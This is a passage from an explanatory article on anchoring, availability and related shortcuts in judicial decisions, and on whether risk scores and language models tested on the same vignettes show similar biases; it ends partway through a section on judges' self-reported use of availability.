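# Cognitive Shortcuts and Confirmation Bias in Judges, and Whether Automated Legal Systems Repeat Them

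## How judges decide and what counts as a bias

A judge is a public official who decides legal disputes in court. In a criminal case, a judge may decide whether the accused waits for trial in jail or at home, which evidence the court may hear, whether the accused is guilty, and how long a prison term should last. In a civil case, where one party sues another, the judge may set the damages, the sum that the losing side pays. Appeal judges review the work of trial judges, mostly on points of law and without hearing the witnesses again. They reverse few decisions, so the trial judge's decision usually stands, whether or not it was right. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, report that about 11% of US federal cases go to appeal and about 15% of those appeals end in reversal, which is fewer than two reversals for every hundred cases filed.

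In a jury trial, jurors decide what happened, while the judge explains the law and controls what evidence they hear. In a bench trial, one judge or a small panel does both jobs. A judge sitting alone may therefore rule a confession inadmissible and then have to disregard it when deciding the case, whereas jurors would never have heard it. Judges, unlike juries, also give reasons for their verdicts. The UK government's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* factsheet (2026) cited that difference when ministers wanted to move more English trials to judges alone. Scottish Legal News (2026) reported that ministers dropped the plan for many cases after lawyers opposed it.

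In England and Wales, magistrates, most of them lay volunteers, hear about 90% of criminal cases, and only 3% of trials go before a jury, according to the Justice Secretary's statement to the House of Commons (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Yet *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* (Berthet, 2022) reports that psychologists have studied mock jurors far more than judges.

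### Heuristic, bias and noise

Judges cannot give every fact in a case file its due weight, so they simplify. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that gives a quick answer, which is often good enough but sometimes wrong in a predictable direction. Bail is the money or conditions on which a court releases someone before trial. In a 1975 study of bail by the psychologists Ebbesen and Konečni, judges said they considered the charge, criminal record, employment and community ties, but the amounts they set followed the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. Rachlinski and Wistrich caution that prosecutors and judges may respond to the same facts, so agreement between them does not prove copying. *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), cites an experiment in which a rule with only two factors best accounted for the bail decisions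 of three quarters of the participants.

A shortcut is not in itself an error, because two factors may contain most of the relevant information, and a judge who relies on them may decide as well as one who considers ten. Errors in judges' decisions take two forms, bias and noise. Bias is an error that leans the same way across many decisions, and when most judges have it, it is a shared bias. Noise is scatter between judges, or between one judge's decisions, on the same facts. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise'*, compare the two to faults in a bathroom scale. A biased scale reads too heavy on average, and a noisy one shows a different weight each time you step on it.

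Suppose the right sentence for a burglary is 24 months. In one courthouse, the prosecutor asks for 36 months. Three judges use the heuristic of starting from that figure, then adjust down to 29, 30 and 31 months. Their sentences are too long by 5, 6 and 7 months, so their average error, or bias, is 6 months, with little noise. In a second courthouse, three judges ignore the prosecutor's request and give 12, 24 and 36 months. Their errors average zero, so they have no bias, even though two of the three sentences are wrong by 12 months.

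A common way to score errors is to average their squares. This average equals the square of the bias plus the variance, which measures scatter. The first courthouse scores 36 + 0.7 = 36.7 and the second 0 + 96 = 96, so on this measure the unbiased court does much worse. Anyone can spot the noise in the second courthouse by comparing its judges, but spotting the bias in the first requires knowing the 24-month figure.

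Judges can give very different sentences for the same case. For *Sentence Decisionmaking* (1981), Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues had interviewers present US federal trial judges with sixteen invented bank robbery and fraud cases, and analysed the sentences of 208 judges. Each case was described by seven facts, such as the offender's age, record and role. The average prison term was 84 months. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein calculated that two judges picked at random differed on average by more than three and a half years on the same case.

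Clancy and colleagues also traced where the variation in prison time came from. The facts of the case explained 45% of it and the judge's general severity 21%. Another 22.8% came from judges reacting differently to particular facts, and about half of that came from disagreement over how serious robbery is compared with fraud. The two judge-related shares total roughly 44%, so the judge mattered about as much as the facts of the case. Clancy and colleagues warned that a real case file holds more than seven facts, and that their figures indicate disagreement but do not measure it precisely.

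Evidence from a Polish examination for new judges answers much of that objection. Uhl and Pickett (2025), in *Noise in judicial decision-making*, collected the sentences that 232 candidates wrote for the same defendant. The candidates worked for 390 minutes from the same court file of more than 100 pages, with their careers at stake. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, where Uhl is a doctoral student, 54% chose a suspended prison term, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. Beginners' sentences may vary more than those of experienced judges, but candidates who want to pass have good reason to guess the conventional answer, which should make their sentences more alike.

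### Measuring error without the right answer

Courts have no known correct sentence, such as 24 months, to compare a judge's decision with. Clancy and colleagues asked judges what each sentence was meant to achieve, and in most of the sixteen cases no single aim, whether deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution or keeping the offender off the streets, won a majority. Judges who want different things from punishment will give different sentences even if none of them reasons badly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly point out that jailing fewer people means more crime by those released, while jailing more means locking up people who would have done no harm, and a lenient judge may prefer one kind of mistake to the other. The defendant's sentence still depends on which judge hears the case, but a difference in severity alone is not evidence of a faulty shortcut.

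Guilt does have a right answer, but courts learn that they convicted an innocent person only if someone later finds the evidence, and hardly anyone looks for guilty people among the acquitted. Predictions about defendants are also hard to check, because no one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have offended if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Even among released defendants, many crimes go unreported, and arrests depend partly on how many police officers a district has. Rachlinski and Wistrich conclude that no study gives a usable estimate of how often politics, prejudice or misjudgment skews a case.

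Researchers can detect when judges are inconsistent. In a vignette experiment, participants decide a written case in which the researcher varies one detail at random. For example, two versions of a robbery file might be identical except that the defendant comes across as likeable in one. Likeability is legally irrelevant information, a fact that by law must not affect the decision at hand. Because judges are assigned a version at random, the two groups should give similar sentences on average. If they do not, the researcher can conclude that at least one group is wrong without knowing the right sentence.

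Vignettes are less realistic than real cases because they are short, no lawyer argues over them and nobody goes to prison. Uhl calls such answers "cheap talk", because a busy judge who skims the page looks the same in the data as one who is truly inconsistent. Berthet rates the vignette evidence on judges as middling for this reason.

Court records come from cases with real stakes, but no two of those cases are identical. The standard example of this problem is a 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings by Danziger and colleagues, in which the chance of parole fell from about 69% at the start of the day to under 20% before lunch. Newspapers took this as proof that hungry judges are harsh. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard then pointed out that the panels heard prisoners with lawyers earliest in each session, and that these prisoners were about twice as likely to get parole as those without. The order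 of the cases may therefore explain much of the apparent effect of hunger.

Court records are more informative when courts assign cases to judges at random. Each judge then receives a similar mix of cases, so persistent differences between judges must come from the judges themselves. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a study of this kind in Cook County, Illinois, where the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences was much bigger under some judges than others. Such a result shows that judges treat race differently, but it leaves open which of them gets it right. Random assignment also helps with selective labels, because the people a strict judge jails resemble people a lenient judge releases, and researchers can observe how the released people behave. This method assumes that a strict judge would jail everyone a lenient judge would. Judges often violate this assumption, but the violations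 tend to cancel out and distort the results very little, according to BI Norwegian Business School (2026).

Confidence in a finding should rise when vignettes and real sentences agree. Clancy and colleagues compared their vignettes with real sentences and found that prior record, age, role and plea had the same order of importance in both for bank robbery. For fraud, only age was out of order. Rachlinski and Wistrich, one of whom is a US magistrate judge, think that researchers go looking for failings and that the literature makes judges seem worse than they are.

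### How far evidence should move a belief

For one part of the job there is a yardstick that needs no answer key. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, states how much a new piece of evidence should change a belief. Its simplest version uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

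The prior odds are the odds of guilt before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if the defendant is innocent. The same calculation works for narrower questions, such as whether a bloodstain came from the defendant.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) works through an example about blood evidence. Before any test, the chance that the defendant left the blood is 1%. His blood matches. A match is certain if the blood is his, and 5% of unconnected people would match by coincidence, so the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. The prior odds of 1 to 99 become 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. Misreading the 5% as the chance that the blood is someone else's gives 95% instead, an error lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. If the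 prior odds had been even, the same match would have raised them to 20 to 1, and about 95% would have been correct.

A witness might then place the defendant in another city. If this testimony is four times as probable when the blood is not his, its likelihood ratio is one quarter, and the odds drop to 5 to 99, about 5%. The result is the same if the witness comes before the blood, so the order in which judges hear independent evidence should not change their conclusion. A prior belief in guilt should count only once, as the prior odds, and should not also make each new item look stronger than it is.

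Most legal scholars do not want trials run this way, and they reasonably ask where the 1% would come from. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects more broadly, in Berthet's summary, that researchers who treat probability theory as the only norm will label sensible behaviour as error. The rule is still useful for cruder checks. For example, a judge who finds the same witness more convincing after deciding to detain the suspect has made an error, whatever probabilities one assigns.

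### Risk scores, judgment prediction and language models

Automated legal systems come in three forms, which differ in what they are built to produce. One is the risk score, a statistical estimate, shown to a judge, of the chance that a defendant will reoffend or miss court. The best-known American examples are COMPAS, a commercial product, and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Most risk scores use old-fashioned statistics, despite the talk of AI. The PSA adds up points for nine factors, and its designers appear to have estimated the weights by regression and rounded them to whole numbers.

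Researchers evaluate risk scores by how often they rank a person who reoffends above one who does not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report values of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial instruments. Someone must also choose the score at which "high risk" begins, a choice that statistics alone cannot determine.

Judgment prediction means training a model on past cases to output the verdict or sentence a court would give. It predicts the judge's decision, whereas a risk score predicts the defendant's later behaviour. A perfect predictor of a biased court would give biased answers. A model trained this way can still improve on the court, because it applies the judges' habits more consistently than they do. In research by Kleinberg and colleagues on bail, a model that learned only to predict the judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges.

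A language model, such as GPT or Claude, is an AI system that reads and writes prose and is trained on large amounts of text. Its makers did not design it for courts, but a user can describe a case in ordinary words and ask for a decision. Researchers can therefore give it the same vignettes they gave to judges.

### What "carrying over" can mean

The claim that machines repeat judges' biases covers three separate possibilities, and the burglary example tells them apart.

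A model may copy errors in the decisions it learned from. A predictor trained on the first courthouse's sentences will predict 30 months because those judges gave 30, while training on the second courthouse's sentences would average out much of their scatter. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, is hopeful about algorithms because they eliminate noise and mental shortcuts, but accepts that they can perpetuate discrimination when it has shaped their inputs or the outcome they predict.

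A language model may show a similar shortcut for different reasons, even if it has never seen a sentence from that courthouse. It might answer 30 months if the burglary file came with a request for 36, and 18 if the request was for 12. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) found that language models answered in line with a known human bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of the situations tested, and attributed such tendencies to the human writing used to train them. But a model that resembles people in general may not resemble judges. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave the older model GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A sympathetic portrait of the defendant had swayed the judges but did not sway the model. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models were less influenced by prestige than humans but more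 inclined to attribute good character to victims, and that their answers varied from one run to the next. Since a model's bias can be weaker or stronger than a human's depending on the shortcut, each shortcut needs its own test.

The remaining possibility is that the software's output biases the judge who reads it. A judge who would have given the burglar 24 months might see the software's figure of 30 and settle on 27, because that figure has replaced the prosecutor's request as the starting point. Or the judge might adopt the 30 outright, which is automation bias, accepting a machine's output with less checking than it deserves. Testing the software alone cannot detect either effect, so researchers have to randomly choose which judges see the output and then compare the sentences.

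## Anchoring on numbers

Anchoring is the tendency for a number seen earlier to pull a later numerical judgment toward it. When judges set prison terms, damages or bail, they have usually already encountered a number in a prosecutor's request, a claimant's demand or a statutory limit.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the standard demonstration in 1974. Participants spun a wheel of fortune, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed, and then estimated the percentage. Those who saw 10 guessed 25%, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%. Psychologists express the strength of the pull as an anchoring index:

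anchoring index = (average answer after the high number − average answer after the low number) ÷ (high number − low number)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 0.36. An index of 0 means the number made no difference, and an index of 1 means answers moved as far as the number did.

### Why the number matters

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. People start at the anchor, see that it is wrong, and move away from it, but they stop too soon, at the first answer that seems plausible. Suppose a judge would accept any sentence from four to eight months for a theft. The judge would settle on eight months after starting from nine, but on four after starting from three.

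Insufficient adjustment can explain anchoring only when the anchor is implausible. A judge has no reason to adjust away from a plausible number such as "six months", yet plausible numbers also shift people's answers, as Englich (2006) points out in *Blind or Biased?*, a review of anchoring in court. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* also reports no evidence that people adjust in one direction away from an anchor.

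The main rival explanation, selective accessibility, is that an anchor affects which facts a judge recalls. A judge who considers whether nine months could be right thinks of facts that fit that sentence, such as a long record of theft, while one who considers three months thinks of facts such as the low value of the goods. Those facts are still fresh when the judge picks a sentence, so the case looks more or less serious. On this account, anchoring resembles confirmation bias on a small scale.

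If that is right, the anchor should change the judge's view of the case as well as the figure. The evidence is mixed. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, cite an experiment by Chapman and Bornstein in which a larger claim raised the damages without making the injury seem worse. Englich cites the same experiment for a different result, that a larger claim made people think the defendant was more likely to have caused the injury.

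Some psychologists think that the anchor changes only which numbers look large. In a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, researchers who test US judges give this example: after you consider whether the average textbook costs more than $7,000, an estimate of $150 seems too small. Bystranowski and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not show whether this theory or selective recall is correct, and that each may explain part of the effect.

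### Sentencing with loaded dice

The best-known experiment on sentencing is in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006). The case was about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. Participants read the case file, which the researchers had written with legal experts, and the relevant passages of the German penal code. They then rolled two dice to determine the prosecutor's demand and wrote the result on their questionnaire. The researchers had loaded the dice so that they always totaled 3 or 9. Participants said whether the demand was too low, too high or about right, and then gave a sentence.

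When the dice showed 3, the average sentence was 5.28 months, and when they showed 9, it was 7.81 months. A 6-month difference between the rolls therefore changed the average sentence by 2.53 months, which gives an anchoring index of 2.53 ÷ 6 = 0.42. Englich reports that 79% of the participants said the dice had been irrelevant to their decision.

The participants in the dice experiment were junior lawyers with some first experience of criminal courts, though people often retell it as an experiment on judges. A companion experiment tested practising judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience. The researchers told them that the demand of three or nine months was random, but did not have them roll dice, and they too gave higher sentences after the higher number. Sentences also shifted in related experiments where the number came from a journalist who telephoned the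 judge, a first-year computer science student in the role of prosecutor, or a spectator who shouted "Give him five years in jail!" Englich reports that experienced judges were as susceptible as junior lawyers, but more certain of their answers.

The 0.42 figure probably overstates how much a stray number matters in a real courtroom, for two reasons. Participants had to compare the random demand with the sentence they thought right, which no court requires. *Combined Anchoring* (Imhoff and Nickolaus, 2021) reports that anchoring can disappear when researchers leave that question out, as it did in one of Englich's own experiments. It also cites a 2015 study by Glöckner and Englich in which relevant numbers had an effect but clearly irrelevant ones did not.

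### Ruling on a $75,000 motion

A number can also enter a case through ordinary procedure, and the judge must then compare the value of the claim with it. US federal courts hear certain disputes between citizens of different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave federal judges a written injury case in which the plaintiff had plainly lost far more than that, and asked how much they would award. Some of the judges first had to rule on a meritless motion by the defendant to dismiss the case for falling short of $75,000.

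The 66 judges who saw no motion awarded $1,249,000 on average, and the 50 who ruled on the motion awarded $882,000, which is $367,000 (29%) less. The legal news site Above the Law also reports both averages, rounded. The index above does not apply directly because only one group saw an anchor, but by a similar measure, the motion moved the average award 31% of the way from the unanchored average down to the $75,000 threshold.

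In some respects this is stronger evidence than the dice study. The participants were sitting judges, and the number came from a kind of motion that defendants do file. The minimum amount for federal jurisdiction also has nothing to do with how badly the plaintiff was hurt. A judge might have taken the motion as a sign that the defendant considered the claim small, but a baseless motion is weak evidence of that and hardly justifies cutting the award by more than a quarter. The case was still a vignette, with the usual limits.

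Knowing a field may not protect people from anchoring. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie write that legal scholars know how long law journal articles are, since many journals cap them at 25,000 words, but that thinking first about a ridiculously high figure would probably still affect their estimates of article length.

### How large the effect is across studies

Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 29 legal experiments with 93 measured effects and 8,549 participants. They measured anchoring with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. In experiments with a control group that saw no anchor, *d* was 0.58 (95% interval 0.44 to 0.73). If answers follow a bell curve, about 72% of people who saw a high anchor would give a higher figure than the average person who saw none. In experiments without a control group, *d* was 0.91 (0.69 to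 1.12). Those experiments typically compare a high anchor with a low one, so *d* includes both an upward and a downward pull, which probably explains much of why it is larger.

Bystranowski and colleagues found some signs of publication bias, meaning that experiments with weak results may have gone unpublished, so the true average effects are probably somewhat smaller than reported. They also found preliminary evidence that legal expertise and the relevance of the anchor change the size of the effect, which does not fit well with Englich's view that expertise makes no difference. Most of the research concerns damages, and the work on criminal sentences comes largely from Englich and her colleagues.

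*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger analysis covering every field, combines 2,601 effects. It reports a difference of 0.825 between high and low anchors, on nearly the same scale, and the difference stays large after correction for extensive publication bias. The effect is smaller or absent when the number is random or when participants have a reason to be accurate, such as a reward. This suggests that anchoring in court is real but that the dice are a poor guide to its usual size, because numbers that seem relevant to the case have more effect.

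### When following a number is reasonable

Unlike a random number, a prosecutor's demand contains information, because the prosecutor has read the file and has probably handled dozens of similar cases. A judge who ignored the demand would lose that information.

Suppose a judge's own estimate of the right sentence is typically off by 6 months, the prosecutor's is off by 12, and their errors are independent. The most accurate combination weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its squared error. The prosecutor's demand then gets a weight of 36 ÷ (36 + 144) = 0.2, so raising it by ten months should raise the sentence by two. The weight would be 0.5 if the prosecutor were as accurate as the judge, and zero if the demand were set by rolling dice. An anchoring index of 0.3 could therefore reflect good judgment in one case and a plain error in another, depending on how accurate the prosecutor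 is relative to the judge.

Real prosecutors may ask for more than they think right, in which case the judge should discount the demand before giving it any weight. They also rely on much of the same evidence as the judge, such as the police report, so the two may share mistakes that averaging cannot remove. If the demand also affects how the judge reads the evidence, as the recall account predicts, the judge counts the demand twice, once in reading the evidence and again in averaging.

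Englich cites analyses of real court files in which judges gave the prosecution's request heavy weight, but as with the bail recommendations, judges and prosecutors may have responded to the same facts. The experiment with the computer science student is more useful evidence of anchoring, because judges followed a proposal from someone with no relevant knowledge. Glöckner and Englich's finding that a number's relevance makes a difference is also more useful, but as evidence that people don't follow every number blindly.

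An anchor can improve a decision. Jurors may know that an injury is serious without knowing whether the pain and suffering calls for $50,000 or $5 million. *From Meaning to Money* found that meaningful reference numbers helped mock jurors choose amounts that matched their own sense of how bad the injury was.

### The last word in court

In German trials, the prosecution gives its closing speech before the defence, and each may demand a specific sentence. Englich argues that speaking second puts the defence at a disadvantage, because defence lawyers in her experiments moved their recommendations towards the prosecutor's demand without noticing. She suggests that defendants might do better if the defence spoke first.

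Imhoff and Nickolaus tested whether the order of the two demands affects the sentence. They gave 475 law students a manslaughter file with police, medical and witness reports. A man had found his partner kissing someone in a bar and hit him over the head with a bottle, and the victim died. The students were randomly assigned to different demands in different orders. Nobody asked them to say whether a demand was too high or too low. Their average sentences, in months, were:

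| Prosecution demanded | Defence demanded | Sentence when prosecution spoke first | Sentence when defence spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

Both the prosecution's and the defence's demands affected the sentence, but the order of the demands made no detectable difference. When the prosecution asked for 48 months more, sentences rose by 13 to 15 months, and when the defence asked for 48 months less, they fell by 17 to 18. In a statistical model of all the answers, each extra month the prosecution requested added 0.29 months to the sentence, and each extra month the defence requested added 0.37. If both sides asked for a year more, the sentence would rise by about eight months on the same facts.

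Some students apparently stayed near the prosecution's figure and others near the defence's, instead of averaging the two. If each of them had averaged the demands, the sentences for 105 and 75 months should have varied about as much as those for 153 and 27, since both pairs average 90. With the prosecution first, however, the standard deviation was 14 months for the close pair and 31 for the distant pair. Two opposing anchors can therefore cancel out on average and still make a defendant's sentence depend more on who decides it. In the terms of the burglary example, the defence's demand removes some bias but adds noise.

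This result does not refute Englich, because the researchers wrote the defence's demand themselves. A real defence lawyer who has just heard "153 months" might ask for 60 where 27 would have been defensible, and the experiment could not detect that. The participants were also students deciding on paper, who could turn back to the earlier demand, though Imhoff and Nickolaus reply that judges also keep notes of both demands. The experiment covered only the closing demands, not the order in which judges hear evidence.

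### What reduces anchoring in judges

The clearest practical lesson of the German experiment is that a defence lawyer should name a number. Imhoff and Nickolaus note that a German defence lawyer who asks only for an acquittal may leave the prosecution's figure as the only one the court hears. It is less certain how low the defence's number should be. Some researchers have found a boomerang effect in damages cases, where an absurd claim makes the claimant less credible and lowers the award. Bystranowski and colleagues cite other experiments in which even extreme claims kept raising awards.

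The US federal sentencing guidelines give judges a numerical range based on the seriousness of the offence and the offender's record, while English guidelines leave judges more room to weigh the circumstances. A guideline range is also an anchor, but it was chosen for a reason and is the same for every defendant in the same category. It should reduce the influence of whatever number a prosecutor mentions, and so reduce the variation between judges. But if the range is too high, every judge starts too high, and the guidelines replace some of that variation with a shared bias.

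A wide sentencing range leaves room for anchoring. German law allows between one and fifteen years for manslaughter, depending on the circumstances. Every demand in the experiment by Imhoff and Nickolaus lay inside those limits, so the law did not stop sentences from shifting by more than a year. Upper limits can also have the opposite of their intended effect. Englich cites experiments in which a cap on damages raised awards, apparently because jurors treated the maximum as a reference point, and others in which a high cap on punitive damages made awards larger and more variable.

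The evidence that warning people about anchoring reduces it is weak. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues, in *Need for cognition, cognitive load, and forewarning do not moderate anchoring effects*, repeated earlier experiments and found that neither a warning nor mental distraction made a difference. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, however, reports smaller effects where researchers offered incentives or tried to reduce bias. These results are compatible if general warnings do little and more specific procedures do more. A judge who knows about anchoring still does not know what sentence he would have given without the prosecutor's number, so he cannot tell how far to correct.

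A more promising approach is for courts to avoid some of the comparisons that preceded anchoring in the experiments. The dice had an effect after participants compared the number rolled with the right sentence, and judges in the damages study had to make the same kind of comparison to rule on the motion. For example, a different judge could rule on a threshold motion, or the trial judge could write down a provisional figure before the closing speeches. Neither would remove useful information, although the provisional figure may itself become an anchor.

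### The dice test on Jev

In October 2026, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues ran a version of the dice experiment on Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI built for fast decisions inside other software (*Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, 2026). Jev returns a choice, or a score on a scale, with a probability for each option; it does not write text. The researchers described a shoplifting case, preceded by one line saying that someone had tossed two dice and giving the total. Jev then rated the appropriate sentence on a scale from 3 to 9 months. The researchers collected 500 responses for each total from 2 to 12.

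The average sentence was 6.248 months at a total of 3 and 6.550 months at a total of 9, a difference of 0.302 months, or about nine days. Dividing this by the 6-point difference between the totals gives Jev an anchoring index of 0.05, roughly an eighth of the figure for people.

| | *Playing dice with criminal sentences* | Imperatrice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Junior lawyers | Jev, 500 responses per dice total |
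| How the number appeared | Participants rolled it and wrote it down as the prosecutor's demand | One sentence about two dice |
| Comparison with the right sentence | Yes | No |
| Possible answers | Open; actual answers ran from 1 to 12 months | Fixed scale, 3 to 9 months |
| Average after a 3 | 5.28 months | 6.248 months |
| Average after a 9 | 7.81 months | 6.550 months |
| Difference | 2.53 months | 0.302 months |
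| Anchoring index | 0.42 | 0.05 |

Anchors pulled Jev in the same direction as people but much less strongly. However, the designs differ too much to conclude that Jev resists anchors better than lawyers do. The sentence about the dice did not present the total as anybody's demand, and Jev did not have to say whether the total was too high. Human participants have sometimes shown no anchoring without that question, so lawyers who read the same one-line remark might also have shown little.

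Some of Jev's apparent steadiness may reflect uncertainty about the sentence. The fixed scale still allowed a strong effect, because Jev could have given 3 months after a 3 and 9 months after a 9, for an index of 1. But the researchers calculated each sentence as an average of the scale's levels, weighted by the probability Jev gave to each. A model that spreads its probability evenly will therefore score 6 months, the middle of the scale, whatever the dice show. Jev's averages were close to that, and its confidence was very low. On a measure where 0 means the probability is spread about as widely as an even split and 100% means complete certainty, average confidence peaked at 17.6% for a total of 7 and fell to 0.8% for a total of 12.

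Sentences fell as the dice total rose from 2 to 4 and generally increased only from 5 upwards, which is not quite the pattern of an anchor either. Over the whole range from 2 to 12, the difference was 0.473 months, which again gives an anchoring index of about 0.05. The margins of error are narrow because Jev was asked about one case thousands of times, so they don't show how it would do on a burglary or a fraud. Jev also made striking errors on probability problems in the same study, so a low anchoring index does not make it a reliable decision-maker.

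### Tests on current language models

A model that can recall an answer doesn't need an anchor to estimate it. This is the main difficulty in interpreting the newest tests, which mostly use factual questions. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) put 50 factual questions to several models, including GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each question came with a number that was either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. The prompt sometimes described the number as the output of an unrelated random generator and sometimes as information from a reliable source.

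Jhang used an index based on ratios, which again runs from 0 for no influence to 1 for full influence. The high anchor was 2.25 times the low one. GPT-6.1 and Sonnet 5.5 had small indices for random numbers. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.039, so its answers were only about 3% higher after the high anchor than after the low one. The much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 0.946. Its answers differed by a factor of about 2.15, so they rose almost in proportion to the anchor.

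Jhang left GPT-6.1 and the Gemini models out of the formal anchoring tests because they already answered too many of the questions correctly. A sentence for shoplifting cannot be looked up or remembered in the same way. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites Owusu and Feldman's finding that models can resist an anchor when they are confident, even if they are wrong, and remain susceptible when their confidence is low, even if they are accurate. Low confidence is appropriate in sentencing, so good results on factual questions may not extend to it.

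Grading is a closer parallel, because the grader must turn a judgement of quality into a number. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models, all now superseded, to score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also said that the text was a revision and gave a score supposedly from an earlier evaluation, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in that condition. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, and their pass rates fell by 22 and 14 percentage points respectively.

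Nothing indicated to the models that the earlier score was random, so part of the shift may be reasonable, like a judge's deference to a competent prosecutor. The added text also included an attempt number, so the score may not have caused the whole shift. In a detailed check of GPT-4.1 on one text, the presence of an earlier score had a large effect, but its size hardly mattered. The German students' sentences, by contrast, rose and fell with the demands.

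The same researchers tried the setup on real decisions about whether marketing messages complied with the rules, using cases where people had already determined the right answer. GPT-4.1 reviewed 222 messages that an earlier system had misclassified. It corrected 21.6% of the errors when it did not see the earlier decision and 11.3% when it did. A court that used a model to check earlier rulings would have the same problem, because the file would include the earlier ruling by design.

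### What reduces anchoring in models

Advice that sounds sensible for people had mixed results with models. When Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to reason step by step about one text, the shift in its score grew from 0.43 to 0.63 points. When they instead warned it to disregard the earlier score, the shift was 0.46. The same kind of warning worked much better on the marketing messages, where it reduced the share of GPT-4.1's correct answers that changed to match an incorrect earlier label from 10.2% to 4.3%.

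Averaging several estimates from a model does not reliably help either. In Jhang's tests, this lowered Qwen's index for random numbers from 0.946 to 0.338 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.039 to 0.197. A court that adopted either method after testing it on one model could worsen anchoring in another.

Deleting the number is the direct solution, as Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude, and it is far easier with software than with a judge. A clerk can remove the damages threshold or the earlier ruling from the prompt, and the model will never have seen it. The prosecutor's demand is harder to remove because it may contain useful information. A court could instead run the same file several times, once without a demand and then with demands such as 12, 24 and 36 months, and see how far the answer moves. This would give an anchoring index for that case, which nobody can obtain from a human judge,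 who can decide a case for the first time only once. The court would still have to decide how much influence the demand should have. It would also need to keep the model's figure from anchoring the judge, as risk scores can.

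## Availability and other shortcuts in judging probability

Many rulings depend on a probability that the judge never writes down, such as the chance that a defendant will commit a crime before trial or that an asylum seeker will face persecution at home. Few case files contain statistics on these questions, so judges estimate, and several mental shortcuts can distort their estimates.

### How availability works

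The availability heuristic is judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Suppose a judge grants bail to a man who has threatened his wife, and a week later he kills her. The newspapers cover the killing for a month. When another man appears on a similar charge, the judge immediately remembers the first. Such killings now seem common, and the judge's estimate of the risk rises from, say, 1 in 500 to 1 in 20. One killing is some evidence about the risk, but far too little to justify such a large change. The killing is easy to remember because of the press coverage and the judge's own part in the case, neither of which makes similar killings more frequent.

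Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated the effect in 1973 by reading out lists of names. One list, for example, had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men. About four in five listeners said that the sex with the more famous names was more numerous, although it was always the smaller group.

The availability shortcut often works, because people usually remember common things more easily than rare ones. In bail cases, however, judges find out when a defendant they released commits a crime, but never find out that a defendant they jailed would have done no harm. A judge who relies on memory will therefore recall many mistaken releases and hardly any mistaken detentions.

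*Behavioral Biases and Judicial Decision-Making in Brazil* (Tabak, Meira and colleagues, 2024) describes what the economist Timur Kuran called an availability cascade, in which news reports of a fairly minor event alarm the public until the government takes large-scale action. Judges read the same news and may be influenced by it too.

### Thin evidence from judges

Direct evidence that availability sways judges is scarce, and Tabak and colleagues concede that it is difficult to construct. They suggest that Brazilian judges who often see the state win tax cases may lean towards the state in the next one, but they offer no data. Even clear evidence of this pattern would prove little, because if the state usually wins on sound claims, a judge who expects it to win is well informed. To isolate the effect of availability, a researcher would have to make a case easier to remember without telling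 the judge anything new about how common such cases are.

Malegiannaki, Chatzopoulos and Tsagkaridis (2025), in *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making*, asked judges about their own habits. They wrote a questionnaire with the help of two judges and sent it to courts across Greece, and 52 judges answered. Three statements measured availability on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Judges gave an average of 2.31 to the statement that a resemblance to an earlier case predisposes their final decision, 2.83 to the statement that remembering a case in detail can influence similar ones, and 2.04 to the statement that, after three similar political cases last week, the fourth will probably end the same way.

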